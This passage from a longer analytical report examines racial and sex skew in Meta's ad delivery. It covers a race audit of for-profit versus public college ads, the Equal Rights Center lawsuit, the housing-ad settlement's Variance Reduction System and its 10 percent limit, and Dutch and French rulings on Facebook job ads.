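In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied the method to race. In the United States, Black students make up 25 percent of students at for-profit colleges and 14 percent at public ones. For-profit colleges have also long aimed their advertising at racial minorities, so a system trained on past behavior might keep doing so even for a college that wanted a balanced audience.

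The researchers chose colleges that admit roughly half or more of their applicants and offer part-time degrees online, so that neither grades nor distance would matter much. Each had at least 5,000 students and was already advertising on Meta. They paired Strayer University, where 79 percent of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7 percent are. The other pairs were American InterContinental University with Fort Hays State, and Monroe College with Arizona State.

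Each audience had 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from different parts of North Carolina. Every pair of ads ran twice, with the regions swapped the second time. Each ad ran for a day at $50, between April 2023 and April 2024. Meta's system for correcting skew doesn't cover college ads.

The first ads were neutral, with a picture of a campus or a logo and the same headline. In a second round the researchers used ads that the colleges themselves had run, choosing for each a face of the race that appeared most often in its advertising. That meant a Black face for the for-profit colleges and a white face for the public ones. Finally, they advertised DeVry, Keiser and Grand Canyon universities, which they took from an Education Department list of schools that had faced legal action over deceptive marketing. The table gives the gap in Black viewers' share of the people reached, with the for-profit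 college higher in every case:

| Pair | Gap with neutral ads, two runs | Gap with the colleges' own ads, two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6 and 7 points | 10 and 11 points |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3 and 2 points | 12 and 13 points |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4 and 5 points | 9 and 12 points |
| DeVry and Colorado State | Not run | 8 and 8 points |
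| Grand Canyon and Fort Hays State | Not run | 5 and 5 points |
| Keiser and Arizona State | Not run | 1 and 2 points |

Fifteen of the 18 gaps are statistically significant, all but the 2-point gap for American InterContinental and the gaps in both Keiser runs. Only ten exceed 5.6 points, the size at which one ad's relative likelihood falls below four-fifths of the other's. Counting any significant gap as harmful, rather than requiring a minimum size, therefore changes the verdict on a good share of the neutral ads and on Grand Canyon. Even so, all 18 gaps point the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 130,000 sets of tests, allowing for either direction.

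Every gap was wider with the colleges' own ads than with neutral pictures. The advertisers share responsibility for this because they chose the faces, but Meta's software turned those choices into different audiences. American InterContinental's gap grew from 2 or 3 points to 12 or 13 with the same targeting and budget.

The interest defence could still apply here, because Strayer is well known as a college with many Black students, and Black viewers may be more likely to know a graduate or recognize the name. Imana and colleagues concede that familiarity and family ties could affect who finds an ad relevant. They tried to limit the effect by avoiding elite colleges and by targeting people in a state with no special link to the schools. They couldn't remove it, because they had chosen each pair of colleges for the difference in their student bodies.

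### When more exposure is the harm

The worry with the lumber and STEM ads was that women saw too few of them. Here, Black users see the for-profit college ad more often, and it may be bad for them. Imana and colleagues cite research finding that students at for-profit colleges default on their loans more often and earn less than comparable students elsewhere. Sociologists call this kind of harm predatory inclusion. A group that institutions once shut out of a good, such as a mortgage or a degree, gains access on terms that leave many of its members worse off. Someone who looked only for missing opportunities would count the extra college ads as a benefit.

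Whether a skew toward a group helps or harms that group therefore depends on what is being advertised. Suppose Howard University, a historically Black college with a strong reputation, ran an ad and 70 percent of the people who saw it were Black. Few people would object on behalf of the Black viewers, though white applicants might have a complaint. The same audience would be alarming if the ad were for a college with a record of misleading its students. The skew has the same size and direction in both cases, so distinguishing them requires judging how good each opportunity is.

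The best remedy also depends on how good a deal Strayer is. Meta could close the gap between the two ads equally well by showing Strayer's ad to more white users, showing it to fewer Black users, or showing Colorado State's ad to more Black users. If Strayer is a poor deal, the first remedy exposes more people to the harm, the second protects some Black users without offering them anything better, and only the third tells more Black users about the public college.

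But someone then has to grade the advertisers, and average outcomes are an uncertain guide. A for-profit program may suit a working parent whom no nearby public college can accommodate, and a school with a bad record may have reformed. Imana and colleagues deliberately included colleges that might have improved, to see whether the old pattern of delivery would persist. An alternative is to object to sorting by race regardless of how good the advertised opportunity is. That avoids the grading problem, but it means objecting to the delivery of the Howard ad as strongly as to that of the Strayer ad.

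The experiment also doesn't show whether Black users saw the for-profit college's ad too often, the public college's ad too rarely, or both. In one pair that used the colleges' own ads, the audience was 54.56 percent Black for the for-profit college's ad and 42.35 percent Black for the public college's. If the eligible audience was half Black, like the uploaded lists, Black users were overrepresented in the first audience and underrepresented in the second. If it was only about 42 percent Black, as Imana, Shen and colleagues estimated for similar lists, Black users saw their share of the public college's ad and far more than their share of the for-profit one. The 12-point gap is the same in both cases, but in the second, the better opportunity was not withheld from Black users.

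### The Equal Rights Center's lawsuit

The Equal Rights Center, a civil-rights nonprofit in Washington, sued Meta in the District of Columbia's Superior Court on February 11, 2025, relying heavily on the college audit. In its *Complaint* (2025), the center alleges that Meta steers for-profit college ads to Black users and public college ads to white users, and so provides "separate and unequal services". It says that Black users lose valuable information about public colleges and that the steering stigmatizes them as less able students. It argues that the for-profit ads do not make up for this, citing high debts, low graduation rates and nearly 24,000 federal fraud complaints against for-profit colleges between 2017 and March 2019.

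The case is based on local law, so the federal retreat from disparate impact does not directly affect it. The D.C. Human Rights Act forbids businesses that serve the public from denying anyone equal enjoyment of their services because of race, and also covers practices with a discriminatory effect. The D.C. Consumer Protection Procedures Act lets nonprofit groups sue on behalf of consumers. The center argues that personalized ads are a service that users receive in exchange for their data.

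The center's claims require different amounts of skew. If Meta's software uses race or a stand-in for it to choose who sees an ad, that is direct discrimination, and a 2-point gap would matter only as evidence. If the center has to rely on the effects of a neutral system, the size of the gap becomes part of the case. The center also accuses Meta of deceiving users by promising each person relevant ads while choosing them partly by race. That claim depends on whether the promise tends to mislead, which doesn't require a particular gap.

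Among the audit's results, the center cites three in detail. The last column is calculated from the audience shares, in the same way as for the LinkedIn ads:

| Ads | Black share, for-profit college | Black share, public college | Gap | Ratio of Black users' relative likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54.00 percent | 46.61 percent | 7.4 points | 1.35 |
| Colleges' own | 54.56 percent | 42.35 percent | 12.2 points | 1.63 |
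| College with past legal trouble | 52.56 percent | 44.26 percent | 8.3 points | 1.39 |

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused on July 24, 2025, in her *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On disparate impact, she required the center to identify a specific practice and connect it to a disparity. She found that it had connected Meta's use of its delivery algorithm to a "higher likelihood" that Black users would see certain ads. She didn't say how much higher, and she cited none of the percentages.

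At this stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual claims as true and decides only whether they could amount to a violation. Meta objected that the center had not alleged how many Black users in the District, if any, had received such ads. The judge replied that this concerned the merits, not the center's right to sue. Meta will probably raise this objection again, because the audit drew its viewers from lists of North Carolina voters, and a gap measured there doesn't establish how many people in Washington missed an ad for a public college.

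Meta also invoked Section 230. Judge Williams held that its protection covers only harms that originate in other people's content. The alleged harm came from the steering, not from anything in the colleges' ads, so Section 230 gave Meta no ground for dismissal. She rejected the argument that there would have been nothing to steer without the ads. The Section 230 holding is the part of the ruling most likely to matter elsewhere, because it would also apply to a job or housing ad with harmless text, though a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts.

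*Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying* (Brody, 2025) reports Meta's position that it gives people the ads most relevant to them and that discrepancies even out at scale. Eighteen gaps in the same direction are evidence against the second claim, at least for these colleges. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, responds to the relevance claim with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which a railroad had refused a Black passenger a seat in its dining car. The Supreme Court held that low average demand from Black passengers did not justify denying service to an individual passenger. By the same reasoning, a Black user who would have liked a public college's ad shouldn't miss it because other Black users clicked on something else.

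The argument is persuasive about stereotyping but doesn't fully apply to ads. Henderson had asked for a seat, so the railroad knew what he wanted. An ad platform has to choose among people who haven't asked for anything, which requires some prediction. The dispute is over whether that prediction may use race or data that stands in for race.

Judge Williams gave Meta until August 14, 2025 to answer the complaint. The case was still pending when Brody wrote in November 2025, and no later ruling seems to have been published. If the case goes to trial on the disparate-impact claim, Meta can argue that a gap of 7 points on a neutral ad is too small to count. The judge has not said what she would compare that gap with.

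## The 10 percent limit in Meta's housing-ad settlement

The US government and Meta agreed on how much skew to accept in housing ads. In January 2023 Meta committed to bringing 91.7 percent of its larger American housing ads within 10 percent of balance by sex, and 81 percent within 10 percent of balance by race, by the end of the year. No other platform seems to have accepted a numerical limit on skew in delivery.

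### How the two sides reached a number

HUD filed its complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged the company with discrimination in March 2019. Meta chose to have a federal court decide the charge. After about three years of talks, the Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022 and settled the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay the maximum legal penalty, $115,054, and to build software, the Variance Reduction System, that would make the demographics of a housing ad's audience more like those of the people eligible to see it. That sum was small for Meta, so the software was the main remedy.

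The agreement contained no limit. The two sides had until mid-December to negotiate one, or the settlement would have lapsed, and they needed a short extension. On January 9, 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the judge a three-page letter with the targets. The letter gives no reason for choosing 10 percent, or for the stricter 5 percent limit that goes with it.

The Justice Department had accused Meta both of using sex and race directly and of running a system with discriminatory effects. Lawyers at the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor pointed out that the limit on delivery deals only with effects. They couldn't tell whether the department thought disparate-impact law applied to advertising in general or was just using the limit as a convenient way to undo direct discrimination. They also expected regulators, especially the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to use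 the settlement's figures as benchmarks for other companies. That looks unlikely now that the bureau has ruled out disparate-impact claims in lending.

### The formulas and the targets

Meta's system compares two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is the baseline:

eligible ratio = ads of any kind shown to the group's eligible members in the last 30 days ÷ ads of any kind shown to all eligible users in the last 30 days

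Its delivery ratio describes the housing ad itself:

delivery ratio = impressions of this ad shown to the group ÷ all impressions of this ad

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and white users, Hispanic users, African American users and a fourth group for everyone else for race. Halving the sum avoids counting a moved impression twice, since moving one from men to women changes both groups' shares. The result is the smallest fraction of an ad's impressions that Meta would have to move between groups to match the baseline.

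If a landlord's ad had an eligible audience split evenly between men and women, and 60 percent of its impressions went to men, the variance by sex would be ½ × (|0.5 − 0.6| + |0.5 − 0.4|), or 10 percent.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, counts race only in aggregate, and adds random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's race from the totals. Meta leaves users out of the sex calculation if their sex is unknown, and out of the race calculation if it can't estimate their race.

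The settlement required Meta to meet targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is within the limit, so some ads could exceed it. The table compares the final targets, which applied from the end of 2023, with Meta's results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

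| Variance limit | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10 percent | 91.7 percent | 95.1 percent | 90.2 percent | 93.7 percent |
| Sex, 5 percent | 84.5 percent | 89.0 percent | 78.3 percent | 86.3 percent |
| Race, 10 percent | 81.0 percent | 85.5 percent | 80.1 percent | 83.8 percent |
| Race, 5 percent | 61.0 percent | 68.8 percent | 56.8 percent | 64.0 percent |

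The targets rose in steps during 2023. For larger ads, the share whose skew by race had to be within 10 percent went from 72.2 percent in April to 76.1 percent in August and 81 percent in December. This suggests that the negotiators based the targets more on how fast Meta could improve than on how much skew people looking for a home should have to accept. The targets for race were also looser than those for sex, which supports this reading, because hardly anyone would argue that skew by race is more acceptable.

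Chance may explain part of the difference between the race and sex targets. If a platform picked viewers at random, an ad with 300 impressions and an audience split evenly between men and women would have an average variance by sex of about 2.3 percent. With an audience that is 60 percent white, 20 percent Hispanic, 12 percent Black and 8 percent other, the average variance by race would be about 3.4 percent. The same limit is therefore harder to meet for race, and errors in estimating race probably add to the difficulty.

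### What the limit allows

The landlord's 60–40 ad has a variance of exactly 10 percent, so it would pass, although women are only two-thirds as likely as men to see it. It would fail the 5 percent limit, which allows at most a 55–45 split. At that split women are 82 percent as likely as men to see the ad, so for an evenly divided audience the 5 percent limit is slightly stricter than the four-fifths rule.

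Because both limits are in percentage points, they protect small groups poorly. An ad could skip a group that makes up a tenth of the eligible audience and still have a variance of only 10 percent. With more than two groups, one variance can also describe very different results:

| | White | Hispanic | Black | Other | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible audience | 60 percent | 20 percent | 12 percent | 8 percent | |
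| Apartment ad A | 65 percent | 25 percent | 7 percent | 3 percent | 10 percent |
| Apartment ad B | 62 percent | 26 percent | 2 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |

Black users are 0.55 times as likely as other users to see ad A and 0.15 times as likely to see ad B. Both ads would count as compliant.

The settlement doesn't limit skew in the ads outside the coverage target, so Meta could deliver up to 8.3 percent of its larger housing ads entirely to men and still meet the target for sex. This is a sensible way to judge a platform, since some ads will be skewed for reasons nobody can control. But a woman who missed an apartment ad couldn't use the 10 percent figure to show that its delivery was unlawful.

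Because the limit applies to impressions, the skew among the people who see the ad can be larger. Meta also measures skew by sex and by race separately, so an ad could exclude Black women and still pass both tests, as it could under the four-fifths rule. Ebadolahi criticizes this and adds that the system ignores disability and national origin, which the Fair Housing Act also protects.

### How Meta corrects an ad while it runs

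Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes the system as a controller that learns by trial and error. The steps are:

1. The landlord publishes the ad, and for a fixed number of impressions Meta delivers it in the normal way.
2. Meta counts those impressions by age, sex and estimated race, in aggregate and with noise added, and compares them with the eligible audience.
3. If the shares have drifted apart, the controller picks a strategy for deciding which auctions to boost. In a boosted auction it raises a multiplier that feeds into the ad's total value.
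4. After the next batch of impressions Meta measures again, and the controller keeps or changes its strategy.

In the earlier auction example, the warehouse ad scored 3.4 cents for Maria (2.4 cents from the bid and the predicted click, and 1 cent from quality) and lost to a shoe ad at 3.7 cents. If it had been an apartment ad and the controller had multiplied its bid by 1.2, the 2.4 cents would have become 2.88, and the ad would have won with 3.88. When too many of an ad's impressions have gone to people like Daniel, the controller can also leave the bid unchanged, so that the ad is more likely to lose than if the bid were raised.

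The controller receives a numerical summary of how Maria has behaved towards content and ads in the past, but not her sex. Meta trained it in simulations to learn which boosts tend to reduce variance for people with similar summaries. Meta acknowledges that these summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, and the system couldn't work if they didn't. So the system treats people differently because of behavior that partly correlates with sex and race, to undo a skew that arose in much the same way.

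The method works less well for ads with few impressions. The controller can adjust once per batch of 15 impressions, so it has 1,000 chances to adjust for an ad shown 15,000 times but only ten for an ad shown 150 times. It also has to balance sex, age and race together, and an impression that improves the balance by race may worsen it by sex.

### Why Meta built it this way

Meta designed the system to correct variance whatever the cause, because it is hard to tell whether a gap comes from rival bids, a spike in traffic, chance or a pattern in the predictions. The system would therefore try to correct a skew caused by price just as it would one caused by a stereotype, which in practice settles the question raised by the STEM ad of whether price-driven skew deserves less concern.

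Meta defends the eligible audience as the baseline on the grounds that it limits targeting. Those limits also require any area that a housing, job or credit advertiser targets to have a radius of at least 15 miles. Ebadolahi wants a goal that doesn't depend on earlier ad delivery, but the eligible ratio is weighted by the number of ads people saw last month, which may itself reflect skewed auctions.

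Meta had its own doubts about the baseline, which ignores how interested people are. The company points out that employment law considers qualifications when comparing hiring rates, and that credit law considers applicants' finances. It also warns that balancing the delivery of one job ad could displace another that the viewer would have found more useful. This objection is serious when two job ads compete for the slot but weak when the displaced ad is for shoes, and Meta could give most cases of the second kind no weight.

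A further worry is that advertisers might move to platforms without such safeguards. Whether they would depends on how much the correction costs them.

### What the reviewer checked

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Guidehouse received a row of data for each housing ad that had ended with at least 300 impressions. Each row listed the eligible audience's impressions by group, the ad's impressions by group, and the variance Meta had calculated. Guidehouse redid the calculation and got the same coverage as Meta on all eight targets.

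That confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the counts that went into it. To test the steps that produced those counts, Guidehouse simulated 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads and ran them through Meta's sampling and race-estimation methods. One weak point was the rule that assigns a user to a racial group once the estimated probability reaches 50 percent. With a 60 percent cutoff, coverage in the simulation rose by about two percentage points at the 10 percent limit and fell by about two at the 5 percent limit. Meta beat its actual race targets by at least 3.7 points, so the choice of cutoff probably didn't decide whether it passed. Guidehouse also recalculated the results as if every ad with doubtful samples or counts had failed, and Meta still met every target.

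Imana and colleagues think this check was too narrow. Guidehouse ran no test ads, so it couldn't independently confirm who had seen which ads, and it received no information about costs. The settlement let the firm request more data, but only what it needed to verify the coverage figures, which don't include costs. If the government and Meta couldn't resolve a dispute over a request, they were to ask the judge to settle it.

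### Running the same ad with and without the correction

Coverage also can't show how much the system changed delivery, because it describes only corrected ads. Meta applies the system to any ad that the advertiser labels as housing, so Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once with the label and once without. Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, so they instead used ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, some of which they expected to skew strongly.

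Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget and got about 1,500 impressions. The audiences were lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Testing each of six ads three times for race and three times for sex produced 36 pairs. The two ads in a pair went to different lists so that they wouldn't compete with each other, but this means other advertisers' bids could have differed between them.

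Without the system, the variance for race was above 10 percent in all 18 cases. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. There was little to correct for sex, because 15 of the 18 unlabelled ads were already within 5 percent.

The test is partly circular because the researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratio and estimated it by averaging the results of the corrected ads. Those results are bound to lie fairly close to their own average, even if that average is wrong. Still, ads for golf and for a hair product aimed at Black women would not normally reach audiences with nearly the same racial make-up, so the system clearly had some effect.

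On average, it also reduced the number of users the labelled ads reached by 9.82 percent and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02 percent. Meta had written that the multiplier does not necessarily change what an advertiser pays, but in this experiment the cost usually went up.

Whether women would gain from such a correction depends on the size of the initial skew. Suppose an ad reached 12,000 men and 8,000 women, and balancing it perfectly cut its total reach by 9.82 percent. About 9,000 women would then see it, 1,000 more than before. If the ad had started at 11,000 men and 9,000 women, the number of women would barely change, and with a smaller initial skew it would fall. Correcting a small skew probably reduces reach by less than correcting a large one, so the true break-even point may be lower. Still, closing a small gap may not help anyone, which is a reason to tolerate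 it whether or not it is unfair.

### When both groups lose

Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. Baumann and colleagues had warned of it in 2024, using simulations of simplified ad markets. According to Imana and colleagues' summary of that work, a fairness rule can lead a platform to close the gap by showing an ad to fewer people, unless the rule forbids a fall in total impressions or the platform shares the cost.

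Levelling down, where fewer men and fewer women see an ad, does not happen just because women cost more to reach. Suppose a landlord spends $100, paying 5 cents to reach each man and 8 cents to reach each woman. The money might reach 1,200 men and 500 women. If it reached equal numbers instead, 769 men and 769 women would see the ad. The total would fall from 1,700 to 1,538, but 269 more women would see it. Both groups can shrink only if the landlord pays more for each person or spends less.

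Imana and colleagues looked for this levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad. In four of them, the corrected ad reached fewer people in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of reach without a similar gain for the other. The cost per person rose in most of the pairs, and the researchers conclude that the system reduces variance partly by making impressions fewer and more expensive. The sample is small and covers one product, and each version of the ad went to a different audience, but the results agree with the simulations and with the average fall in reach across all 36 pairs. The settlement doesn't prevent this, because an ad shown to 500 men and 500 women meets the limit as well as one shown to 5,000 of each. The researchers suggest requiring that total impressions not fall, or having Meta absorb part of the cost. Some philosophers hold that levelling down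 is no improvement, an argument that bears on when unequal exposure wrongs anyone.

### Job and credit ads

The warehouse employer would label its ad as a job ad, which the settlement doesn't cover. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta promised to extend the system to job and credit ads in the United States. Meta says a broader category for financial products and services replaced credit in January 2025.

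When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad with different labels, the results were:

| Label | Black users' share of impressions |
|---|---|
| None | 60 to 65 percent |
| Employment or credit | 55 to 60 percent |
| Housing | 43 to 44 percent |

The estimated baseline was 42 percent, so the ads with employment or credit labels had a variance of roughly 13 to 18 percent and would have exceeded the housing limit. The researchers infer that Meta holds itself to a looser standard for ads that no court oversees, and they want it to publish its targets for these ads. The evidence comes from ads for one product, run for a day at a time, and none of it measures skew by sex. But it suggests that a correctly labeled job ad could still reach a heavily skewed audience.

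### Leaving out the largest ads

Coverage counts every ad equally, whether it has 1,001 impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues worked out what Meta could exempt by choosing which ads to leave uncorrected. Meta doesn't publish the figures they needed for housing ads, so they used about 33,000 political ads from 2024. A few of those ads accounted for most of the 1.3 billion total impressions.

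At the 10 percent limit, Meta's target for race leaves out 19 percent of ads. A random 19 percent of ads would account for about 19 percent of impressions, but the largest 19 percent would account for 78.9 percent, so Meta could meet the target with that share of impressions uncorrected. At the 5 percent limit, the target leaves out 39 percent of ads, and the largest 39 percent would account for 90.3 percent of impressions.

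Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta does this, and the available evidence weakly suggests that it doesn't. Meta expected its system to work better on larger ads, and Guidehouse reported slightly higher coverage for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. These figures are inconclusive because they group ads with 1,001 impressions together with ads with a million. Setting a separate target for each size of ad would remove the loophole, as would reporting the share of impressions within the limit as well as the share of ads.

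### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and compared the combined results with those of a single $20 ad under Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 further comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. So the loss of reach seems to come from how Meta built its system, not from the goal of balanced delivery. A government agency has tried budget splitting in a real campaign.

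Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. The researchers could split their budget only because they had voter lists with each person's race and sex. Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by either. The researchers suggest that Meta split budgets itself, with the race estimates it already uses.

Splitting an ad budget by race is cheaper and more transparent than Meta's system, but it might be harder to defend in court. Meta's system never looks up an individual's race, while a budget split would use race to decide which campaign a person could see. The Justice Department now argues that the fear of disparate-impact liability pushes companies into making decisions by race, and it could easily use a budget split as an example.

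### After June 27, 2026

The settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice had called it the first court oversight of Meta's ad targeting and delivery in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. The two sides could have asked the judge to amend the agreement before then, and either could have applied to end it early.

No public record seems to show that they did either, or that anyone marked the end date. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's November 2025 copy of the docket in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* has no entry after January 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists five reviews by Guidehouse, the last revised in December 2024. The department last updated that page in January 2025, so there may have been later reviews.

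The settlement has most likely expired. If so, Meta no longer has to meet any coverage target, and the court can no longer enforce one, because it kept jurisdiction only for the term of the agreement. The government's promise not to sue over the same practices would also have expired, but a new suit seems unlikely while HUD is trying to repeal its own disparate-impact rules.

Meta may still be running the system voluntarily. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, has a copy of a September 2026 Meta help page that still lists housing, employment and financial ads as a special category. But the category existed before the Variance Reduction System and also triggers the limits on targeting, so the page is no evidence that Meta still corrects delivery. An outsider could check fairly cheaply by repeating the experiment with the housing label, at $40 a pair.

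## The Dutch and French rulings on Facebook job ads

Meta announced its correction system for ads in the United States only. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France ruled that the company's delivery of job ads to Facebook users in their countries discriminated by sex. Neither body set a limit like the 10 percent in the American settlement. Under the European test they applied, if a practice seems to put one sex at a "particular disadvantage", the company must show otherwise.

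### The Global Witness tests

Both rulings grew out of experiments by Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain. It first tested Facebook's job ads in the UK in 2021, and 96 percent of the people who saw a mechanic ad were men. By June 2023 it had run such tests in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK.

The ads linked to real vacancies. For the Dutch test, the Curaçao Chronicle reports, Global Witness bought nine gender-neutral ads for jobs listed on the recruitment site Indeed. It asked Facebook to show them to adults in the country and set no other targeting. Advertisers also have to choose an objective, and Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that it chose clicks, so Facebook looked for the people it thought likeliest to follow the link. (In the American driver-job experiments, asking for reach instead narrowed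 the gaps but did not close them.)

The table shows results that the British news site Ekklesia published when Global Witness filed its complaints. The last two columns are calculated from those results, the first of them on the assumption that the baseline is half men and half women. The second does not rely on that assumption and gives the largest share of the baseline that the less-reached sex could make up with the ad still meeting the four-fifths threshold.

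| Job advertised | Where | Audience | Relative likelihood for the less-reached sex, even baseline | Largest baseline share at which the ad meets four-fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Six countries | 90.9 percent men | 0.10 | 11 percent |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries | 78.6 percent women | 0.27 | 25 percent |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97 percent women | 0.03 | 4 percent |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79 percent men | 0.27 | 25 percent |
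| Psychologist | France | 88 percent women | 0.14 | 15 percent |
| Pilot | France | 75 percent men | 0.33 | 29 percent |

Global Witness did not control for qualifications, which weakens some of these results much more than others. If women are 10 percent of licensed airline pilots, an audience that is 25 percent women would mean that, relative to their share of licensed pilots, women were three times as likely as men to see the pilot ad. The receptionist ad's skew is harder to explain this way, because few receptionist jobs need a license and men would have to be 4 percent or less of the suitable people.

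The tests also did not control for who was online while each ad ran, but this is a smaller problem because the Dutch ads all had the same targeting and can be compared with each other. By the figures in the table, women's likelihood of seeing an ad, relative to men's, was more than 100 times as high for the receptionist job as for the chef's job. The American lumber and cashier ads differed by a factor of about 51. Ordinary daily changes in who uses Facebook could not produce a gap that large. Differences in training and interest could produce some of it, and Global Witness did not use pairs of similar jobs, which would have ruled out training as a cause.

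### The Dutch ruling

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, a state-funded body that reviews discrimination complaints. The Institute ruled on February 18, 2025. The complainants' lawyers at Prakken d'Oliveira summarize its reasoning, which went roughly as follows:

1. Showing job ads on Facebook is a service, so Dutch equal-treatment law binds Meta Ireland, the company that provides Facebook in Europe.
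2. The tests were enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination by sex.
3. Meta had to refute that presumption and failed.
4. Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to neutralize the effect, and it had not shown that it did so.

The first step of the Dutch ruling closes the gap that Title VII leaves between the employer and the platform. Under the ruling, Meta is responsible for its own service, regardless of who offered the job.

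The third step explains how a test with such loose controls could succeed. Meta knows who was online, what each auction cost and who clicked. It could have tried to show that retailers outbid the mechanic's employer for women, or that the women who saw the ad ignored it. Meta disputed Dutch jurisdiction throughout. On the substance, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, it acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute reasoned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can build a biased profile of a user and then reinforce it.

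Meta responded publicly that advertisers cannot target job ads by gender. That is true but irrelevant, because Global Witness had not targeted by gender.

Meta's admission raises the question of why the Institute called this indirect discrimination. The Institute's guide for employers, College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Recruiter of computer?*, describes direct discrimination as an algorithm selecting on a protected characteristic such as sex, and indirect discrimination as selecting on a criterion that only seems neutral. If sex was one of the inputs that decided who saw the receptionist ad, direct discrimination seems to fit at least as well. The label affects how much the size of the gap matters, because a company can try to justify indirect discrimination, while direct discrimination by sex has only narrow exceptions and does not require a gap of any particular size.

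The complaint also alleged age discrimination, and Global Witness had found that Facebook showed some ads more to certain age groups. But the Institute found no age discrimination, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, in *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview with the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. Bannor gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the age gaps were too small or something else was missing. A reason would have been useful because this is the only measured skew the Institute accepted.

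### The French ruling

The Défenseur des droits, an independent French authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached much the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. The complaint came from Global Witness and two French groups, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The authority said the system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" (translation from HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*) and classed this too as indirect discrimination.

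Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) sets out the reasoning. Women made up 94 percent of the audience for an early childhood job ad, and men made up 85 percent for a pilot job ad. The authority also relied on research showing that algorithms can automate discrimination. It concluded that the results allowed a presumption of indirect discrimination, with a separate loss for each sex. Men and women each miss jobs held mostly by the other sex, and women may lose more if the jobs they miss pay better. On this view, the two skews do not cancel out even if a platform shows each sex the same total number of job ads.

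The 85 percent figure differs from the 75 percent that Global Witness gave in 2023, and neither body explains the difference. The two figures would give variances of 35 and 25 percent against an evenly split baseline, both far over the American limit. The authority had no threshold to apply, so it did not need to settle which figure was right.

The French rights watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France take the measures needed to make job ads non-discriminatory and report back within three months. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*.

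### "Particular disadvantage"

The EU's directive on equal treatment of men and women at work, Directive 2006/54, defines indirect discrimination as an apparently neutral practice that would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage compared with the other, unless the practice is justified. French law has a similar definition and also covers practices that are merely capable of having that effect. The definition in a 1997 directive referred to a "substantially higher proportion" of one sex. The current definition doesn't mention a proportion, so claimants can use statistics, sociological studies or other evidence.

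The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets the directive, has never set a numerical threshold. The closest it came was in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), about a British rule that workers could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met the condition, a gap of 8.5 percentage points that made women 0.89 times as likely as men to qualify. The Court thought the share of women who qualified did not appear to be a "considerably smaller percentage" than the share of men. But it added that a smaller gap could count if it persisted and stayed fairly constant over a long period.

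Later rulings have mostly relaxed the requirement. *CHEZ* (2015) concerned a company that placed electricity meters out of reach, six or seven meters up, in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town. The Court held that a particular disadvantage need not be a serious, obvious or particularly significant case of inequality. But that ruling was about ethnic origin. In sex discrimination cases, the Court still often looks for a significantly greater proportion of one sex among the people affected, though it accepts other forms of proof.

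In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court also set out its preferred comparison, which takes, for each sex, the proportion who met the condition and the proportion who did not. If this method were applied to an ad, a platform could argue that the disadvantage is negligible because nearly identical proportions of men and women did not see it. Both equality bodies instead reasoned from the make-up of the ad's audience, which is all that an outside test can measure.

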